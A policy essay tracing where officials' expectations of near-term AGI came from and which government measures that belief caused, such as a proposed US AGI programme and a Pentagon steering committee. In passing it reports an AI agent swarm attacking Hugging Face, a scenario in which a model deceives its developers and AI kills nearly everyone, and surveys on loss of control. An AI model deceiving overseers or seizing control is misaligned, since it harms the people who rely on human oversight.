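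Even careful writers can define a threshold too loosely for readers to tell whether it has been met. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose observable events that would make them rethink their plans. One of their examples, an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself, is fairly clear. Another is AI systems having "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's figures for August, the share was 26 per cent if Claude had to do most of the work, but over 90 per cent if it only had to play a substantial part, so the company had passed the threshold only under the looser definition.

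The AISI directors' forecast is the next that will need this kind of precision, because 2027 is weeks away and they did not say how large a speed-up would count as considerable. They could use AISI's own measure of hacking ability and predict, for example, that its doubling time will fall from February's 4.7 months to less than three months by the end of 2027.

However, hacking is a poor proxy for AI research. Sarma and colleagues want developers to measure the automation of their own research in a standard way. At present, Anthropic counts the share of tasks that Claude leads, while OpenAI counts the hours its agents work for each researcher, so nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more of its research.

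## Where the expectations came from

Officials who passed on somebody else's forecast often got it from someone at an AI company. Governments also heard about AGI from published scenarios, scientists, former company staff and their own testers. Many of the people behind these sources had worked for the same few companies or got information from them.

### What the developers predicted

In April 2024, Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025, according to an article that the AI Now Institute cites. On 23 September, Sam Altman wrote on his website that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which he said it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there. Two thousand days would end in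 March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032. The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, adds "just" to Altman's wording.

In October 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that extremely capable AI could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In January 2025 he expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. In January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away (Fortune, 2026), a range that also ends in January 2028. He added in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could also be "considerably further out".

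Demis Hassabis began with a longer estimate. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, according to StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*. That July he put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at 50 per cent. His definition was stricter than most, requiring AI to match people at every kind of thinking. Infobae's *El director de Google DeepMind señala solo un 50% de probabilidad* (2025) describes the test he proposed. A system would attempt tens of thousands of mental tasks that people can do, then a few hundred leading experts would spend a month or two looking for flaws. If they found none, he would be fairly sure it was AGI.

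Hassabis then shortened his forecast twice in 2026. At Davos in January he still said AGI was five to ten years away, and that AI was "nowhere near" inventing a theory like Einstein's or a new kind of art. By May he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to AI agents. In October he shortened his estimate to two or three years, which means 2028 or 2029. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus compared the January and May forecasts and agreed with the January one. He did not expect AGI this decade.

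In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He gave no date for AGI, but he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, he had thought a pause made little sense. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

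On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta argued that AI no longer lacked intelligence, because research on AI takes much less of it than the Riemann hypothesis. He said the remaining work was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. This may make the work sound too easy, because nobody can tell whether a new training method works without training a model. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* reported that Musk declared the same day that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

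### Who spoke first

The table pairs officials' statements with earlier ones by company heads.

| Official | Statement | Earlier statement by a company head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | AGI in "one to three years", 17 September 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 | 5 months |
| Jake Sullivan | Some experts expect very fast progress this decade, 24 October 2024 | Altman: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | 1 month |
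| Ben Buchanan | Something like AGI in Trump's term, 4 March 2025 | Altman: AGI in Trump's term | 2 months |
| Ursula von der Leyen | AI approaches human reasoning in 2026, 20 May 2025 | Amodei: very capable AI as early as 2026 | 7 months |
| Josephine Teo | A "country of geniuses", 29 January 2026 | Amodei: the same phrase | 3 days |
| Kim Yong-beom | AGI within five years, 27 April 2026 | Hassabis, at a meeting with South Korea's president | Same day |
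| Ursula von der Leyen | Help laboratories to "pace the frontier", 16 September 2026 | Amodei: the same phrase | 4 days |
| Andy Burnham | AI near a "tipping point", 30 November 2026 | Wang: "superintelligence is arriving" | 8 days |

A company head said something similar before each official did, but this is only limited evidence that the officials got their expectations from the companies. Executives talk about AGI so often that at least one will have said something similar before almost any official speaks. Buchanan had worked on AI and chips since before ChatGPT, and someone who has just left the White House would naturally use a presidential term as a deadline. Burnham was relying on AISI's letter.

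Borrowed phrases are better evidence of where officials got their expectations. Teo named Amodei as her source, and von der Leyen used his phrase while relying on unnamed company heads. Teo's case also shows how a forecast can lose its caveats. Amodei had said it could take much longer, but according to the report of her speech, Teo said the geniuses he had predicted would emerge within the next year.

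Officials wrote about some dangers before the developers' warnings of 2026. Chinese regulators had covered loss of control, and so had Hawley and Blumenthal in their bill, but they gave no dates.

### Scenarios, scientists and staff

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long account of how AGI might arrive step by step. He argued that growth in computing power and better algorithms each made training about three times as effective every year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in four years. Similar growth in the four years to 2023 had taken models from the level of a young child to that of a bright school pupil, so he thought another such jump by 2027 could produce an AI able to do a researcher's job. Copies of it could then make a decade of progress on algorithms in a year. He wanted the laboratories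 to protect their secrets from China and expected the US government to be running an AGI project by about 2027 or 2028.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four others in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, which uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models. During 2027 the agents become better than people at coding, then at AI research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. When staff find signs that the latest model is deceiving them, the company and the government have to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other they slow down and keep control. Vice President Vance had read it by the following month, and his worry that a pause would help China is also central to the story.

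Both documents extend past trends into a period when AI does the research, and nobody had observed such a period. Fisher and Severini describe an early example of this kind of argument. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Aschenbrenner had much better evidence because he extrapolated from measurements of AI itself, but he still had to guess how much computing power a human-level researcher would need.

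Geoffrey Hinton was the scientist officials heard from most often. He had no company to promote when he briefed Congress and the EU's leaders, though he had worked at Google for ten years until 2023. When he left, he was the most cited researcher in computer science. But Fisher and Severini note that he has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists more to temperament than to technical knowledge, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed". He is an expert on how neural networks work, but his estimate of when AI will overtake people is also a personal judgement.

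People also brought their expectations with them when they changed jobs. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to the American AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist at the British one. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped plan Biden's chip controls, later joined Anthropic. Hiring from AI companies gave governments staff who understood frontier models, but it also meant that governments' own experts might have formed their views inside a company.

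Officials who had been investors held more sceptical views. Sriram Krishnan, like David Sacks, had been a venture capitalist. He came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, a large investment firm.

Government testing bodies and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack provided evidence that did not depend on an executive's forecast, but this evidence did not show when AGI would arrive. Amodei predicted when a worse attack would happen, and anyone who repeats his date relies on his judgement about how fast the agents will improve.

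### Two trials

Officials who only repeat developers' forecasts should change their predicted dates for AGI when developers do, even if the models have not changed much, while officials who weigh the evidence should respond to measured progress. The two can be told apart only when developers' forecasts and measured progress suggest different timelines.

In January 2025, Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By August, he was calling the term not useful. That month, Krishnan announced that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong", and Sacks called AGI overhyped. Their remarks followed Altman's change of tone and the poor reviews of GPT-5, but went against METR's measurements, which showed no slowdown.

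But neither man had given a date earlier that year, so it is unclear whether they had changed their minds or had found a good moment to say what they already believed. Not all developers had become more cautious, either. Hassabis had given his 50 per cent estimate for 2030 only weeks before. In November 2025, von der Leyen's office backed away from her forecast because scientists had criticised it.

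In autumn 2026, developers' forecasts and measurements of AI capabilities both gave officials more reason to expect AGI soon. Between January and October, Hassabis had moved his predicted dates about five years earlier. Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded AISI's trend for hacking ability, and Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Burnham and von der Leyen became more alarmed, as we would expect whether officials were relying on the developers or on the measurements.

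Trump dealt directly with the heads of AI companies but did not adopt their dates, and Scott Bessent called their warnings alarmist. Both had access to the same executives and test results as anyone in Washington. Neither wanted to regulate the industry, and their politics probably affected what they said at least as much as the executives or the test results did. Sanders, who wanted to regulate it, repeated the most alarming forecasts.

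Two tests are weak evidence, especially when one of them can't distinguish between the explanations. Hardly any official gave a date twice, so comparing Krishnan and Sacks with the ministers who spoke in 2026 means comparing different people. A fairer test would compare dates the same official gave before and after a period when developers became more optimistic but the models didn't improve, or when the models improved but developers didn't become more optimistic.

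### The argument that AGI talk is hype

The AI Now Institute argues that companies use the prospect of AGI to raise money and win political favours. It says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a machine that will one day solve climate change can excuse almost any amount of electricity used to build it. The institute says the same prospect lets governments neglect the harm AI does now. It also argues that warnings about extinction help the companies by making their products seem all-powerful and encouraging a race with China.

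The institute compares this to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme the Reagan administration started in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan. It spent $1 billion on ambitious AI and failed even by its own standards. Its failure is a good warning against trusting a promise out of fear that a rival country might get there first, but it doesn't show that the present promise is false. Today's models can already do a great deal that the programme's systems never could.

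Shrishak and Birhane make a similar case about Brussels. They object to an "AI first" policy under which organisations consider using AI whenever they make strategic decisions. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on its own chatbot project, which uses cloud contracts that had already cost nearly €200 million. But the Commission could have wanted a chatbot without expecting AGI, and it needed cloud computing anyway.

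*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the promises survive because nobody can check them in the present. Hype about a gadget fades when the gadget disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future, so investors keep paying. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks venture capital drives this process, and that it gives private companies power that ought to belong to democratic governments.

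Altman's "few thousand days" fits the theory well, because he allowed for a delay of any length. Musk's forecast fits less well, because it was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was, though he kept making predictions. Hassabis has made his idea of AGI easier to test. He proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Venture capital doesn't always encourage belief in AGI, since Sacks and Krishnan, who both come from venture capital, have dismissed it.

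The critics are right that executives try to influence governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits struggle to rouse. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis has acknowledged that he used urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to discount his tone and perhaps his dates.

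A warning about AI can also benefit the company that issues it. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic would begin by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for such work. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Investors evidently did not expect the plan to cost Anthropic much.

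Defenders of the developers reply that these companies see results months before anyone else, and that people with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions. The companies' staff see the results early too, and more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found the letter's claims serious enough to justify preparing now, preferably with measures that would do little harm if the claims proved wrong.

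The second point supports the claims about danger better than the predicted date. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about Anthropic than most of the critics. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to a driver speeding through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants them to stop. His argument depends on nobody knowing where the edge is. Lifland, a member of the *AI 2027* team, also rejects Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and wants AI research paused as soon as possible. So these people are not repeating the companies' message, though they still learn about new models largely from what the companies publish.

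Common Dreams quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who agreed with much of Wang's warning but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Fithian wanted public debate to "stop taking its cues from the AI industry". That would be easier if outsiders had access to the same information as the companies. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access employees have, and by November some had started work at Anthropic. Officials could learn a good deal from them if Anthropic let them speak freely.

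## What governments did because of the expectation

Most of what governments did about AI could have had several motives. A government that builds data centres may expect AGI, but it may also want economic growth or fear falling behind China, and it would order much the same chips in each case. Four questions help to decide how much a belief in near-term AGI mattered:

- Does the text of the measure, or the reason officials gave for it, mention AGI, superintelligence or self-improving AI?
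- Did the measure come after the officials behind it had formed the belief?
- Would another motive, such as rivalry with China, cyberattacks or growth, have been enough?
- Would the measure still make sense if AI stopped improving?

Officials' wording can be a misleading sign of whether they expected AGI soon. Trump's renaming order repeats "Super Intelligence" but contains almost no predictions, while Biden's advisers probably had practical reasons for avoiding the term AGI. Timing can rule out an expectation as the cause of an earlier decision, but it can't prove that the expectation caused a later one.

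The questions about other motives and about a halt in progress are more useful because they help show what a government would have done without the belief. In January 2026, for example, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race and aims to make troops "more lethal and efficient" (Department of War, 2026). Rivalry is enough to explain that aim, and the AI available then could already serve it.

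Below, a measure counts as caused by the belief if no other motive would have been enough to produce it. It counts as partly caused by the belief if another motive would have produced something similar but the belief explains a distinct part of the measure.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. Its 12 members can only give advice. In November 2024, all 12 approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which makes 32 recommendations and lists the ten most important. The first on that list is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

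The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs in about three years. The commission's version would rely much more on private companies. The government would fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms through contracts lasting several years. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority the government can assign to its orders. A chipmaker would have to fill a DX order before serving its ordinary customers.

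The recommendation includes no budget or date. It defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress could not have told when the programme had succeeded.

The commission's evidence was mostly about rivalry. It argued in a chapter of the same report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), that a country with a lead in key technologies would shift the balance of power in its favour. But it found that the United States already led in AI models and total computing power, and that the United States and its partners had an advantage in advanced chips. It said China was having "mixed success". None of the chapter's key findings mentions AGI. The commission also noted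 that China built an atomic bomb in 1964 through a national programme. This shows that Beijing can organise such an effort, but not that it had begun one for AGI.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics replied that the commission had published no evidence for this. They compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. They also found basic mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", which was never a real product.

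*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a later paper by one of the commission's own policy analysts, further weakened Helberg's claim. It sides with the specialists who think Beijing is relying on wide adoption rather than a single breakthrough. The spending fits this view. Four big American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put the Chinese total at $98 billion. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as training Alibaba's largest model.

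Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy or had to adopt it because American export controls limited its supply of chips. A country that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips might spend its money the same way.

The commission could have made a better case without claiming that China was racing. If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage and takes years to build, waiting for proof of a Chinese programme might mean starting too late. But a publicly announced American race would give China a good reason to race too. The recommendation also does not explain how anyone would keep control of the AGI.

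Congress does not seem to have created the programme. The closest thing to funding for it is the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration put this money in a separate $350 billion package, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated". Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" to pass such a package, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The Pentagon argued that the package would make large, one-off investments easier, but that argument applies equally to investments unrelated to AGI.

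The commission's belief in AGI led to the recommendation, though rivalry with China was also necessary. Rivalry alone would have justified more money for military AI, but not a crash programme to build AGI, which makes sense only if AGI seems reachable within years. The commission finished its research in October 2024, four months after Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, but there is no proof that it got the idea from him.

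### The Pentagon's committee

Thirteen months after the commission reported, Congress put AGI into law on a much smaller scale. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provides for a steering committee. The defence authorisation act is one of the few bills Congress reliably passes every year, which helps to explain why this measure succeeded while separate AI bills stayed in committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the act as Public Law 119-60.

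The committee's members are very senior. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its co-chairs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard, as well as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and its heads of purchasing, research, intelligence and budgeting.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives them six tasks:

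- write a policy for testing, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain
- assess where adversaries are heading, including any attempt to build AGI
- work out how advanced AI would change the work of military commanders
- develop a strategy for using it that keeps people in decisions where practical and lets them override the machine
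- plan defences against an adversary's advanced AI

Senator Mike Rounds had wanted the committee to focus more narrowly on AGI. In the US Senate text of his bill, he defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". He also asked for ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. The final law omits the definition and the funding request, and includes more on risk and human control. Reporters still saw the law as an AGI measure, for example in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

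The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet at least every three months, report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and close at the end of 2027. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, and nothing published since seems to have settled whether it exists or has met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that neither has happened.

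Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates, who will produce an acceptable document and avoid the harder disagreements. But they point out that similar committees have helped the Pentagon modernise its software, and that this one will have 11 months after the report to put its ideas into practice.

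On 3 March 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, asking for a staff briefing within 60 days. His office published the letter as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gained a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect an advanced system in a secret Chinese data centre. He wrote that many experts thought AI might soon match people at various tasks, including AI research, but added, "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly."

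A cautious form of the belief, that AGI might come soon enough to need a plan, caused this measure as well. Rivalry with China would explain the committee's work on adversaries. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, had cited China's pursuit of advanced AI when he proposed a separate Pentagon initiative, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*. But rivalry doesn't explain why the Pentagon needs a policy for machines nobody has built, and the committee would have little left to plan for if AI stopped improving.

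### Verdicts on the main measures

The table applies the four questions to these two measures and to others from each of the cases.

| Measure | Mentions AGI or similar? | Came after the belief? | Another motive enough? | Sensible if AI stopped improving? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review commission: AGI programme (proposed) | Yes | Probably | Not for making AGI the goal | No | Caused |
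| Defence act: steering committee | Yes | Yes | Only for studying adversaries | Hardly | Caused |
| Biden: chip controls of 2022 | No | Unclear | Yes, China's armed forces | Yes | Explained without it |
| Biden: government tests of new models | Yes, AI that develops dangerous AI | Unclear | Yes, for most tests | Mostly | Partly caused |
| Trump, 2025: H20 chip sales to China | No | No, advisers doubted AGI was near | Yes, market share | Yes | Explained without it |
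| Trump, 2026: the name "Super Intelligence" | In name only | No clear forecast | Yes, AI's unpopularity | Yes | Explained without it |
| Trump, 2026: accord with six companies | In name only | No clear forecast | Yes, the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Explained without it |
| Congress: Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (not passed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most tests | Mostly | Partly caused |
| Congress: Sanders–Casar ban (not passed) | Yes | Yes | Only for rules on existing AI | Only those rules | Caused |
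| European Commission: flexible budget (proposed) | In a speech | Yes | Yes, the pandemic and war | Yes | Explained without it |
| European Commission: gigafactories | In a related plan | Unclear | Yes, for much of the computing power | Partly | Partly caused |
| Britain: Manchester Compact (proposed) | Yes, in the letter behind it | Yes | Partly, the incidents of 2026 | Mostly | Partly caused |
| Britain: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No | Unclear | Yes, cyberattacks | Yes | Explained without it |
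| China: AGI clause in the five-year plan | Probably | No forecast | Yes, a long-term research goal | No | Explained without it |
| UAE: Stargate UAE | No | No forecast | Yes, selling computing power | Mostly | Explained without it |
| South Korea: national AI model | In related statements | No, the goal came first | Yes, fear of losing American models | Yes | Explained without it |

The expectation that AGI is a few years away led to three measures, but none has yet restrained a company or paid for a data centre. Congress can ignore the commission's advice, and the proposed ban is still in committee. Only the steering committee has been written into law, and it cost Congress almost nothing.

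Where the belief was a partial cause, it usually added something to a measure that officials had other reasons to want. For example, it added self-improvement to the dangers covered by Biden's tests of new models. The judgement about the gigafactories is the least certain. If AI stopped improving, Europe would still want computing power but would have much less need for centres that can train the next generation of models.

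The method probably understates the belief's influence. Nearly every AI measure has some other respectable motive, and officials don't have to write down all their reasons, as Gregory Allen said of the chip controls. The belief can also make a government act sooner or spend more on a measure it would have adopted eventually. A historian would need early drafts and budget requests to detect that, and most of these are not public.

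Doubt about AGI can shape policy too. It may have made the H20 decision easier, though Howard Lutnick's commercial argument was enough by itself.

### Officials who changed little

Some officials talked about human-level AI or human extinction and then, for different reasons, governed much as before. Ursula von der Leyen's Commission postponed rules for high-risk AI, Kanishka Narayan kept his plan for more British ownership of technology, and Josephine Teo continued training workers to use AI.

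Politicians rarely stay in office long enough to finish such work. Biden's team had 88 days to carry out its memorandum. The steering committee's report will reach Congress weeks after Democrats take over both chambers, and two senior Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee, including Rob Wittman of Virginia, have lost their seats, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. Their successors may not care about a committee they did not create. Short terms also discourage precautions, because a minister who slows down AI angers companies immediately, while any disaster this prevents might have happened after the minister left office.

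Uncertainty has a similar effect. In September 2026, DiMolfetta reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more (*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of those surveyed worked or had worked in the Defense Department. Engineers wouldn't accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster in an aircraft, but an official who believes that figure also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that control won't be lost, in which case closing down a profitable industry would look like a terrible mistake. Commissioning a study is much easier to defend, whether or not control is lost.

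Officials also lacked an agreed remedy, a problem Ezra Klein raised with Ben Buchanan. Section 1533 of the defence act, for example, covers AI that the Pentagon already uses. It gives the department until June 2027 to write a method for assessing its models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance standard for the models to meet, partly because a fixed standard might soon be out of date. The rules define a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a very powerful model used by a small team could escape assessment.

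The White House may leave much of this work to the industry. Jay Clayton may allow AI companies to set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

The hardest obstacle is that people who expect the same future want opposite policies. On 23 September 2026, the day Sanders introduced his ban, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, whose job entitles him to a seat on the steering committee, rejected calls to slow down. He said AI was "accelerating quite rapidly" and described a unilateral slowdown as disarmament, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Hegseth's strategy, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making AI do what people intend).

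A senator who became convinced that superintelligence was two years away could vote to fund a race to build it or to imprison the people running that race. Convincing more senators would not necessarily produce a majority for either policy, and might only make each side more determined to stop the other.

In some cases the simplest explanation is that the official did not really believe the forecast. One way to tell is to see whether the official took easy steps, which need neither a long term in office nor an agreed remedy. Banks asked for a briefing, and Burnham published his advisers' letter. The Pentagon did less well. It adopted the name "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). But the office it chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only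 three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department may have struggled to hire qualified people, but it did not need to settle when AGI would arrive before filling the other seven posts.
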